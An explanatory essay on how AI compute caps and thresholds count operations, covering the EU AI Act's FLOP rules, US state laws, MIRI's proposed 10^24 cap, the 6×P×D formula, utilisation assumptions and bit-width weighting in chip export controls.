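# Defining and Metering a Unit of Computation for AI Caps

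## What a compute cap is and what its unit has to do

In writing about AI, "compute" can mean the chips on which developers build and run AI systems or the amount of calculation those chips perform. A compute cap limits the amount of calculation. Whoever sets the cap picks a number of elementary operations and forbids anyone under their authority to use more, either to train a system (adjust its internal numbers using large amounts of data) or to run it afterwards.

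Most people who want to limit AI would rather limit what a system can do, but nobody knows that until the system has been trained, and by then a dangerous one may already exist. A developer can estimate the size of a training run before starting it. That is the main argument for counting operations in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, an essay by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has drafted an agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. The team also concedes that the accounting has "technical ambiguities" and that the definitions need more work. A cap of 10^24 operations (a one followed by 24 zeros) can't be very firm until someone defines what counts as one operation.

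### Caps, thresholds and the numbers attached to them

A compute threshold resembles a cap, but a developer that exceeds it must report, test or publish something and may then carry on. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, recommends using training compute this way, as a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked on returning to office, contained the first such threshold. The European and American laws that now name an amount of computation all use it as a threshold.

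The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single operations, such as additions and multiplications, on numbers with a movable point. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than that in total, which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model this way based on its capabilities or impact, and it can amend the threshold as technology changes. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines the operation broadly, to include "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers".

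California's threshold is ten times higher. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", including those used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The same wording appears in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Both take effect on 1 January 2027, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* and Davis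 Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) report, though the Illinois audit duty starts a year later. A July 2026 legal alert on Mondaq put only a handful of models above 10^26, with projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

None of the three states forbids anyone to cross the threshold. A developer above it must publish a transparency report and notify the authorities of serious safety incidents, and one with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Before California's bill passed, legislative staff called it a "very light-touch approach" built on transparency (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). New York and Illinois come closest to a prohibition, since a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a covered model in either state without a current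 disclosure statement on file. A developer that has filed one may use any amount of computation.

True caps exist only in proposals. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) drafts a treaty under which states would ban the development, possession and use of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulate those between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP. Miotti calls both limits thresholds, but the upper one is a cap.

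MIRI's example agreement is similar. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training (further training of a model after its main run) above 10^23 FLOP. Developers would have to declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and get approval in advance, and the governing body could monitor or pause them. People could keep using models that predate the agreement, including those above the cap. The limit is low by current standards. MIRI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, and that a run at the cap would cost around a million dollars. No government has adopted the agreement, and the paper that proposes it, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), acknowledges that the political will does not yet exist.

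MIRI's agreement caps the training of models but not running them. The paper's argument is that controlling training is enough, and less invasive than controlling use, if nobody has yet trained a system that could do catastrophic harm when run. Once such a system exists, governments would have to control both. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency to oversee both from the start, legal limits on computation, and a lower threshold above which safety standards apply.

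A cap on a running system has to specify whether it applies to one answer, to one copy of the system per second, or to every copy at once, a question that a training cap mostly avoids. Answering one request takes far less computation than training, but the requests to a widely used system can together exceed the training total by several orders of magnitude, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out. It can also be unclear what a training cap should cover. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) records a disagreement over whether a threshold should count only pre-training, the main run on a large body of data, or also post-training and use.

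A cap needs a better-defined unit than a threshold does. Suppose two honest engineers count the same training run and one gets twice the other's total. Under a threshold, the likely harm is that a developer files an unnecessary report or fails to file a required one, and in Europe the Commission can still classify the model by other means. The same discrepancy under a cap could determine whether the run is legal. Developers would also have a much stronger motive to choose the counting method that gives the lower total, because it would let them train a bigger model.

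### Bits, operations and machines

A bit is the smallest piece of information a digital machine stores, either 0 or 1. A row of n bits can take 2^n patterns, so 8 bits give 256. A number format is a rule that assigns a number to each pattern. In an integer format the patterns stand for whole numbers, for instance −128 to 127 with 8 bits. Floating-point formats work like scientific notation in base 2. One bit holds the sign, some hold the leading digits, and the rest hold an exponent that shifts the point, so 6.5 is stored as 1.625 × 2^2. The standard 32-bit format keeps about seven significant decimal digits, and the standard 16-bit format about three. The number of bits used for each number is called the bit width, or precision.

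A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers, typically an addition or a multiplication. FLOP counts measure an amount of computation, while FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled. By the same analogy, a chip's FLOP/s rating corresponds to the car's speed. Many writers use "FLOPS" for either the amount or the speed, which makes the two easy to confuse.

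MIRI's essay calculates that sixteen H100s, a common Nvidia data-centre chip, would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. Dividing that total by 16 chips and the number of seconds in 730 days gives about 10^15 FLOP/s per chip. This is close to the H100's peak rate for 16-bit numbers, but the chip is many times slower at full 32-bit precision, so the calculation assumes a number format. Miotti's draft treaty defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, while MIRI's summary of its limits doesn't specify a format.

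Most of the arithmetic in a modern AI system consists of multiplying tables of numbers, or matrices, by lists of numbers, or vectors. Take a matrix with four rows and four columns and a vector of four entries. The first entry of the result is

y1 = w11·x1 + w12·x2 + w13·x3 + w14·x4

which takes four multiplications and three additions. Four rows make 16 multiplications and 12 additions, 28 operations in all. Chips usually proceed a little differently. They start a running total at zero, multiply one pair and add the product to the total, then repeat. One multiplication followed by one addition is a multiply-accumulate, or MAC. Because the first product in each row now also gets added to something (a zero), the count becomes 16 multiplications and 16 additions, or 32. By convention a MAC counts as two operations, but many chips carry it out as a single instruction, and an engineer who counts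 instructions would report 16.

The difference between the first two conventions shrinks as the matrix grows. For a matrix with n rows and n columns, they give 2n² − n and 2n² operations, a relative gap of 1/(2n). That is 12.5% in the small example and about 0.01% for a matrix with 4,096 rows, a size closer to real use. The choice between counting a MAC as one operation or two is more serious because it changes the total by a factor of two at every size.

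To compare algorithms independently of any particular chip, theorists count the steps each one takes on an idealised machine. A model of computation is the mathematical definition of such a machine and its steps.

The Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, has a tape divided into cells, a head positioned over one cell, and a finite set of internal states. In one step it reads the symbol under the head, writes a symbol there, moves the head one cell left or right, and enters a new state, according to a fixed table. Because the head moves only one cell per step, reaching a number stored a thousand cells away takes a thousand steps.

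The random-access machine is closer to an ordinary computer. Its memory is a row of numbered registers, each holding a whole number, and a step is one simple instruction, such as copying a register, adding two numbers or (in many versions) multiplying them. Register 1,000 is as quick to reach as register 1. On this machine the four-by-four product takes the 28 or 32 arithmetic steps plus some for fetching and storing. A Turing machine takes many more steps because it works through every digit of every number and moves along the tape in between, so its count also depends on how long the numbers are.

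Overhead is the growth in steps when one machine simulates another. It is a constant factor if the simulation takes at most a fixed multiple of the original number of steps, however long the computation. It is polynomial if a computation of T steps takes at most a fixed multiple of T^k steps on the other machine, for some fixed power k. According to the invariance thesis of complexity theory, reasonable models of computation can simulate one another with at most polynomial overhead in time.

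### Four tests for a unit

A unit for a cap must first be defined for every kind of hardware that somebody might use. If a chip does the four-by-four product with 8-bit integers instead of floating-point numbers, it performs the same multiplications and additions, but the number of floating-point operations falls from 32 to zero. The American statutes close that gap by counting integer operations as well. It is less clear that they cover a device that applies four voltages to a grid of sixteen resistors and reads the four sums as currents. The addition happens physically, so there may be no separate operations to count.

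Re-encoding the same work must also not lower the count. For example, multiplying 3 by 7,005 gives 21,015, which contains both 3 × 7 = 21 and 3 × 5 = 15, so one multiplication does the work of two. The same trick applies to the matrix, because the entries in any one column all multiply the same number. Packing the rows in pairs reduces 16 multiplications to 8. It also halves the additions, as long as the sums stay small enough not to spill into each other. Each operation now handles wider numbers, however, so a unit that ignores size would halve the count for the same work. In principle, this differs from using a better algorithm that does less work, though the line between the two can be hard to draw.

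The unit must also be measurable, preferably by someone other than the developer. California has written a version of this test into law. By January 2027 and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must review the definition of a covered model, considering whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. MIRI holds that inspectors can verify a total from outside by monitoring the chips, though a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips. The agreement would require monitoring of clusters as small as 16 H100s, which MIRI admits is probably too small to watch reliably.

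The last requirement is that the unit track dangerous capability, which the cap is meant to limit. Training compute tracks it only loosely. More compute lowers a model's prediction error fairly smoothly, but its effect on practical abilities is harder to predict. The relationship also changes over time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall threefold each year, so that after two years a run of 10^24 would match one of 9 × 10^24 today. Miotti's treaty describes its numbers as "imperfect proxies" and provides for a review at least once a year. MIRI's agreement restricts research on algorithms as well as computation.

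No choice of unit can stop algorithms from improving, so a fair test of a unit holds the algorithms fixed and checks whether runs with equal counts produce models of roughly equal ability. A count that gives equal weight to a 4-bit addition and a 32-bit multiplication could fail even this test.

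## The floating-point operation as the legal unit

A FLOP count includes the floating-point additions and multiplications in a training run. It excludes the processor's other work, such as copying numbers between memory and its arithmetic units, comparing numbers, and using integer arithmetic to locate the next number in memory.

The effect of the omission depends on the operation. A neural network is a chain of layers, and a typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and passes each result through a simple function, often just a comparison with zero. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the matrix takes about 33.6 million operations and the simple function takes 4,096, based on the table in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Counting the simple function therefore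 adds about 0.01% to the total.

The operation count leaves out memory copies. The chip has to fetch nearly 17 million matrix entries for that layer, and in data-heavy work memory speed, rather than arithmetic speed, often limits the chip. Epoch AI's table even lists zero operations for an embedding layer, which looks up a stored list of numbers for each word.

The AI Act's definition is wider because it also includes any "assignment" involving floating-point numbers. To a programmer, storing a number in memory is an assignment, so a literal reading of the Act would count a lot of copying. The methods the Commission recommends count only arithmetic.

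The EU definition doesn't cover integer arithmetic, which the American state laws do count. A run that used only 8-bit integers would therefore count in full under California law and, on a literal reading, not at all under EU law. So far this makes little practical difference because most training uses floating-point numbers, as Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They think this could change, so they write simply of "operations". The American wording also doesn't exclude the integer operations used to locate numbers in memory, though the legislators presumably didn't mean to count them.

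### The Commission's counting rules

An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explains how the Commission expects developers to count floating-point operations. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they don't bind developers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

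The annex matters for more than the 10^25 threshold. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose, and so subject to the Act's basic duties, if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate either language, or images or video from text. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* mistakenly gives this threshold in "floating point operations per second", which is a unit of speed. Reaching that speed would take about 100 million H100s.

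Under the annex, all operations count equally whatever their floating-point precision, so a 32-bit multiplication counts the same as an 8-bit one. Developers may estimate the total by any method, provided that in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must document their assumptions. The Commission allows the margin partly because developers may have to estimate before training ends. Once a developer knows a model will pass 10^25 operations, it has at most two weeks to notify the Commission, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

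A developer that reports 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used almost 1.29 × 10^25 and still be within the margin. That is tolerable in a rule that selects models for further scrutiny, but under a cap it would raise the real limit by up to 30% for any developer whose best judgement was an underestimate.

The annex describes two methods in detail. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

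Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L their running time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U the utilisation, meaning the average share of that peak the chips achieve. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results. In Heim and Koessler's example, one Nvidia A100, with a peak of 312 × 10^12 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at 100% utilisation, which real training runs don't reach.

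A developer still needs to know the number format even if all operations count equally. An H100 has a peak of 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s at 16 bits and roughly twice that at 8 bits, so the same chips running for the same time can produce very different totals.

The other method starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Most of them are entries in the matrices. D is the number of tokens (words and fragments of words) that the model processes during training, including repeats. In one of the annex's examples, a model went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion.

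### Where the factor of six comes from

Training on a piece of text involves a forward pass and a backward pass. In the forward pass the model turns the tokens into predictions. In the backward pass the training program starts from the error in those predictions and works back through the layers to find how each parameter should change.

The four-by-four matrix has 16 parameters, four inputs x1 to x4 and four outputs y1 to y4. The forward pass uses each parameter in one multiply-accumulate, which counts as two operations, so the matrix requires 32 operations.

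The backward pass reaches this matrix with four numbers, g1 to g4, which give the change in the error for a small change in each output. The program then has to find out how the error depends on the inputs, because an earlier layer produced them and also needs correcting. This takes another matrix-vector product, down the columns this time. For the first input it is

h1 = w11·g1 + w21·g2 + w31·g3 + w41·g4

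and all four inputs together take 32 operations. The program also has to find out how the error depends on each parameter. The parameter w12 multiplies x2 and contributes to y1, so the answer for it is g1·x2. That is one multiplication for each of the 16 parameters, plus one addition each to combine the result with those from other tokens, which makes another 32.

The backward pass takes 64 operations, or four per parameter. With the forward pass, the total is 96, or six per parameter. Every token goes through the whole model, so training a model with P parameters on D tokens takes 6 × P × D operations.

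The two-to-one ratio of backward to forward work is an approximation. The first layer has no earlier layer to correct, so its backward pass takes about half as much work. Updating the parameters takes further arithmetic, but developers usually do it once for a large batch of tokens, so it adds almost nothing per token. If a developer freezes part of a model, leaving its parameters unchanged while the rest learns, the program skips the last 32 operations in the example and the factor falls to four. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) calculate the same factor in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre.

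### When the formula fails

The Commission offers the formula only for some large, dense language models built on the transformer. A dense model uses every parameter for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. If a mixture-of-experts model has 700 billion parameters but uses 70 billion for each token, putting the full number into the formula overstates the model's computation tenfold. Erben and colleagues count only the active parameters, as does Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which sets out the rules for its public database of models.

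A dense model's parameter count also includes its embedding tables, which involve no arithmetic. For the small translation model that introduced the transformer, Epoch AI calculates 3.1 × 10^8 operations per token in the forward pass. Doubling its 2.1 × 10^8 parameters would give 4.2 × 10^8, about a third too many. Embeddings make up nearly 30% of that model's parameters but usually a much smaller share of a large model's. For image networks, doubling the parameter count can give too few operations. Many of these networks apply the same small set of parameters at every position in a picture, so each parameter is used in far more than two operations per forward pass.

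Long texts cause a more serious undercount. A transformer relates each token to the tokens before it through an operation called attention, and part of that arithmetic involves no parameters. The model represents each token as a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width. For each pair of tokens, it multiplies two such lists to get a score, then uses the score to weight a third list. These two steps take about 4d operations. In a text of L tokens, a token has L/2 predecessors on average, so each layer does about 2dL of these operations per token. An ordinary transformer layer has about 12d² parameters, which account for 24d² operations. The operations the formula omits therefore equal a fraction L/(12d) of those it counts. Including the backward pass roughly triples both amounts, so the fraction stays the same.

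For a model with a width of 8,192, about right for 70 billion parameters, the part the formula omits is one twelfth (8%) of the part it counts when texts are 8,192 tokens long. When texts are 131,072 tokens long, the omitted part is a third larger than the counted part, so the formula gives less than half of the true total.

The annex has a footnote on this, but its condition looks wrong. It requires the number of parameters to be much larger than one twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. For a context of 131,072 tokens, that means much more than about 11,000 parameters, which any large language model has. One twelfth is the right fraction, but it applies to the model's width, and the Commission probably wrote "parameters" by mistake. A developer who trained on very long texts and relied on the footnote could report less than half of the real figure.

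Most training so far has used shorter texts. Erben and colleagues checked the formula on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, with about 5% of training on texts of 131,000 tokens. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. They recommend the simple formula in most cases, and a finer one if training moves mainly to texts of more than 100,000 tokens or if the hardware estimate is very different.

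### One model, two totals

Llama 3 70B is a dense model with 70 billion parameters, and Meta says it trained the Llama 3 models on over 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

which is well below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

In the model card, the technical description published with the model, Meta reports 6.4 million GPU-hours on H100s, or about 2.3 × 10^10 chip-seconds. At the H100's peak 16-bit speed of 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s, that would be 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation in its worked examples, which would make the total 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold.

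The result depends on utilisation, which the card doesn't give. Utilisation falls short of 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and some calculations can't start until others finish. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%. Among the cases that Epoch AI collected, GPT-3 was at about 25%, and one Google system reportedly reached 62%.

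| Assumed utilisation | Total for Llama 3 70B (FLOP) | Source of the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.6 × 10^24 | Low end of the range in Erben and colleagues |
| 28% | 6.3 × 10^24 | The value at which the two methods agree |
| 30% | 6.8 × 10^24 | Epoch AI's suggestion for large language models |
| 44% | 1.0 × 10^25 | The value at which the total reaches the EU threshold |
| 50% | 1.1 × 10^25 | The Commission's worked examples |
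| 60% | 1.4 × 10^25 | High end of the range in Erben and colleagues |

Measuring utilisation would settle the matter, but the usual measure already assumes an operation count. Engineers often compare the number of tokens the chips process per second with the maximum they could process at peak speed. They calculate that maximum by dividing peak speed by the operations each token requires, which is about 6P for a dense model. Putting the resulting utilisation into the hardware formula therefore just gives back 6 × P × D. This circular method gives a utilisation of 28% for Llama 3 70B. Counters on the chips would give an independent figure, but they would also count recomputation, in which the chip recalculates intermediate results that it didn't have room to store. The Commission lets developers leave recomputation out.

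The lower total is probably more accurate. For a dense model trained on texts of 8,192 tokens, the formula's known errors come to several percent, whereas the 50% utilisation figure is only a convention. Correcting for attention raises the formula's total to about 6.8 × 10^24 and the implied utilisation to 30%, which is believable for a run of this size. Card hours may also include time when the chips were idle.

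One of the annex's examples has the same weakness. Model H has a billion parameters, and the Commission calculates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP from 370,000 H100-hours at 50% utilisation. For the formula to give that total, the model would have had to process about 108 trillion tokens, three times the highest token count the Commission gives for any language model in the annex. Either the chips ran far below 50% utilisation or they did a lot of work that the formula doesn't count.

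The 30% margin can allow both estimates for Llama 3 70B, even though they put the model on opposite sides of the threshold. If the true total were 8.1 × 10^24, it would be within 30% of both 6.3 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25.

### Whether the details matter

There is no settled standard method. The closest the industry has is the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, a body that large AI developers set up. It recommends counting every numerical operation equally, whether integer or floating-point, and accepts both methods, though it calls the formula more precise and often preferable. It also lets developers leave out small items, such as embeddings and added constants, as long as all the approximations together change the total by less than 5%. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) called the Forum's guidelines the only openly available ones its authors knew of,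 and cautioned that the Forum represents industry interests. The Commission's annex, published five months later, follows the Forum on equal counting, on accepting both methods and on leaving out recomputation.

The better method depends on who is using it. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has the information, because a hardware estimate usually requires a guess about utilisation, and Heim and Koessler also prefer counting. Erben and colleagues, including Heim, recommend the hardware method for regulators. It works for any training technique, and a cloud provider can check much of it without seeing the model's design or the size of its dataset, which developers often keep secret.

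Their study also compares the two methods on 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough to use both. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so the gap of 1.8 for Llama 3 70B is not unusual. Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both figures and that regulators average them. The body of the study uses the geometric mean and its annex uses the harmonic mean, which for Llama 3 70B give 8.5 × 10^24 and 8.1 × 10^24 respectively. Averaging a calculation with a guess does not obviously improve on the calculation. The better reason to ask for both figures is that a regulator could use a large gap between them to decide where to look for an undercount.

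Heim and Koessler acknowledge that the lack of a standard method creates ambiguity, but argue that the exact details are "not critical" while the compute in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, the gap for Llama 3 70B amounts to about five months of growth, and the Commission's 30% margin to a little over two. Erben and colleagues similarly argue that mistaking a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for one of 4 × 10^25 has little effect when regulators set thresholds in powers of ten.

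This is a good argument for thresholds. A developer whose model falls just below the threshold this year will probably exceed it with the next one, and the regulator loses a few months of reports. But the argument assumes that models keep growing, which a cap is supposed to prevent. Under a cap, leading developers would plan their runs to finish just below the limit, and a discrepancy in the counting would give some of them an advantage for as long as the cap lasted.

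Under MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP, a developer that had to assume 50% utilisation could use about 560,000 H100-hours, while one that could claim 28% could use just over a million on identical chips. The agreement would have to fix the utilisation figure or specify who measures it and how. It could set the figure at 100%, which would overstate the computation in every run but prevent disputes over utilisation. It couldn't leave the choice to developers, as the European rules do. *FLOP around and find out LLM training workload size*, a forum post about estimating training runs from outside, notes that today's thresholds depend entirely on developers' own reports, and that an agreement between rival countries can't assume that everyone complies.

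## Number width: low precision, integers and bit-weighted units

The European Commission and the US Commerce Department treat number width differently when counting operations. For the AI Act, the Commission counts a 4-bit operation and a 32-bit operation as one each. For export controls on chips, the Commerce Department multiplies operations by their bit width, so one 32-bit operation counts as much as eight 4-bit ones. A cap could follow either rule. Developers choose the width, and they have been choosing shorter and shorter numbers.

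### Formats and the circuits that multiply them

In a floating-point format, the exponent bits set the range of numbers the format can represent, and the fraction bits, which hold the leading digits, set how finely it separates neighbouring numbers. FP32, the standard 32-bit format, has 8 exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. BF16, a 16-bit format that Google devised for neural networks, has 8 exponent bits but only 7 fraction bits, so it covers the same range with less precision. FP8 has fewer exponent bits and fewer fraction bits than either. The usual FP4 has 16 bit patterns, which represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives.

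INT8 is the 8-bit integer format. Ternary weights are coarser still, since each parameter is −1, 0 or +1. Low-precision formats work because the program keeps a separate scaling factor for each group of numbers. With a factor of 0.01, an FP4 value of 3 represents 0.03.

| Format | Bits | π in this format, without scaling | One-digit products in a multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 3.1415927 | 576 |
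| BF16 | 16 | 3.140625 | 64 |
| FP8 (with 3 fraction bits) | 8 | 3.25 | 16 |
| FP4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| INT8 | 8 | 3 | 64 |
| Ternary | about 1.6 | 1 | 0 |

The last column shows why multiplying shorter numbers takes less circuitry. A multiplier circuit does long multiplication in binary, multiplying each digit of one number by each digit of the other. Two n-digit numbers therefore produce n² one-digit products, which the circuit then adds up, so its size grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. A floating-point multiplier does this only for the fraction and an implied leading 1 (24 digits in FP32, 8 in BF16), and adds the exponents. A ternary weight needs no multiplier, because the chip only has to copy a number, flip its sign or drop it.

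In practice, halving the width usually makes a chip about twice as fast, not the four or more times that this reasoning implies, because the rest of the chip shrinks more slowly than the multipliers. The adders that keep the running totals, the registers that hold numbers and the wires that carry them shrink at best in proportion to the width. A bundle of wires that delivers 32 numbers at 16 bits, for example, can deliver 64 at 8 bits. The H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits.

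Designers can build chips whose speed does not exactly double when the number width halves. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gives speeds for two versions of Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100's. Both do 5,000 trillion operations per second in FP8. In FP4, the GB200 does 10,000 trillion and the later GB300 does 15,000 trillion, three times its FP8 speed.

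### How export controls came to weight operations by width

Export officials ran into this problem long before anybody proposed to cap AI. For more than a decade up to 2006 they rated computers by composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). They worked out the speed of each arithmetic unit at every width it supported, multiplied each speed by a weight, and kept the highest result. For numbers of W bits the weight was

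L = 1/3 + W/96

which gives 1 at 64 bits, 2/3 at 32 bits and 1/2 at 16 bits. The weight falls more slowly than the width. Suppose a processor can split its 64-bit circuits to do four 16-bit operations at once. It then does four times as many operations at half the weight, and its rating doubles although nobody has added any circuitry.

By the 2000s cheap personal computers did this to speed up sound and video. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, concluded that counting short-number operations overstated these machines' scientific ability by up to a factor of two. CTP also did not distinguish clusters of ordinary processors from vector supercomputers, which have special instructions for long lists of numbers and which the Bureau considered much more important to national security.

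The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced CTP with adjusted peak performance (APP). The 40 states of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control group, had agreed on APP the previous December. APP counts only additions and multiplications on floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more, and multiplies the speed by 0.9 for vector processors and by 0.3 for all others. Officials had heard other suggestions since 1999, from counting processors to including the speed of memory and connections, but rejected them because the terms were hard to define or because vendors would have had to reveal more proprietary data.

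APP suits simulations that need many exact digits, but it is a poor measure of AI chips. A chip that does only 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic has an APP of zero, no matter how fast it can train a model. So when the United States restricted AI chips in October 2022, it used a new measure, bits × TOPS (trillions of operations per second), with a limit of 4,800.

The problem this time was the word "operations". One commenter objected that the Bureau hadn't defined it and the industry had no consistent definition. Another noted that the rule's mention of bit-manipulation operations might cover any kind of data processing, and asked how to classify a part for a network router. The Bureau conceded that the calculation was ambiguous, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced it with total processing performance (TPP). TPP rates a single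 chip, while APP still applies to whole computers made of many chips.

The formula is in the control list's entry 3A090, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reprinted in corrected form:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulates, in trillions per second. The factor of 2 follows the convention of counting a multiply-accumulate as two operations. The bit length is that of the wider of the two numbers being multiplied, so the width of the running total has no effect. Integer and floating-point arithmetic count the same. If the chip can work at several widths, its highest TPP counts.

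For the H100 the two relevant results are

16 bits: 989 × 16 = 15,824

8 bits: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

where 989 and 1,979 already include the factor of 2. Both come to about 15,800. At 32 bits the chip does only about 67 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of about 2,100, which the rule ignores.

A chip falls into the strictest category if its TPP is at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a high enough density (TPP per square millimetre of silicon). Separate limits apply to memory bandwidth. A second category covers less dense chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with these limits. It does 296 trillion FP8 operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, so it falls outside both categories as long as its density is below 3.2. Developers under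 a compute cap could be expected to fit their work to its limits just as carefully.

The measure was still in use in late August 2026, when Bureau of Industry and Security regulations required anyone applying for a licence to export AI chips to state the chips' total TPP.

### Three ways to weight an operation

TPP measures speed, but a cap needs an amount of computation. The corresponding amount is a bit-weighted count, in which each operation counts once for every bit in its wider input.

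Research on quantisation (converting a neural network's numbers to a shorter format) often uses a steeper weighting called "bit operations", which counts each multiply-accumulate as the product of the two numbers' widths. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers counts as 256, two 8-bit numbers as 64 and two 4-bit numbers as 16. This follows the size of the multiplier circuit, whereas the bit-weighted count is closer to the speed of real chips. The two measures also treat inputs of different widths differently. Multiplying a 4-bit weight by an 8-bit input counts as 32 bit operations, half as many as for two 8-bit numbers, but the TPP rule counts it as a full 8-bit operation.

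Taking a 64-bit operation as 1, the five measures assign these weights to shorter ones:

| Measure | 64 bits | 32 bits | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count (European Commission) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CTP | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| APP | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bit-weighted count (as in TPP) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Bit operations | 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.016 | 0.004 |

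### What low-precision training achieves

Whether a cap should weight operations by width depends largely on how much a model's quality falls when developers train it with fewer bits per number. If quality doesn't fall, a 4-bit operation is as useful as a 16-bit one and should count the same.

Training in 8 bits instead of 16 seems to reduce accuracy very little. The best-known example is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek did most of the matrix multiplication in FP8, but kept the running totals in wider numbers and some sensitive parts of the model in 16-bit or wider formats. In test models trained both ways, the FP8 version's prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version's, which DeepSeek considered no more than the usual variation between runs.

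In *Scaling Laws for Precision*, Kumar and colleagues (2024) trained more than 465 small language models at various widths and found that using narrower numbers has an effect like removing some of the parameters. The effect is slight at first and grows quickly at the lowest widths. If each operation is counted in proportion to its width, as in a bit-weighted unit, there is a best width for any given budget, because wider numbers waste bits and narrower ones harm the model too much. They estimate this width at 7 to 8 bits. However, their largest test had 1.7 billion parameters and 26 billion tokens, or about 2.7 × 10^20 operations by the simple formula. A run at MIRI's proposed cap would be nearly 4,000 times larger.

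Nvidia has since lowered the estimate. It built a 4-bit format, NVFP4, into its Blackwell chips, and in 2025 its researchers used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. The model performed about as well as a version trained in FP8. By the simple formula, the run took about 7 × 10^23 operations, just below MIRI's cap, so the result is informative about runs of the size the cap would allow. However, it is only one model, trained by the company that sells the chips, and the researchers kept some layers at higher precision.

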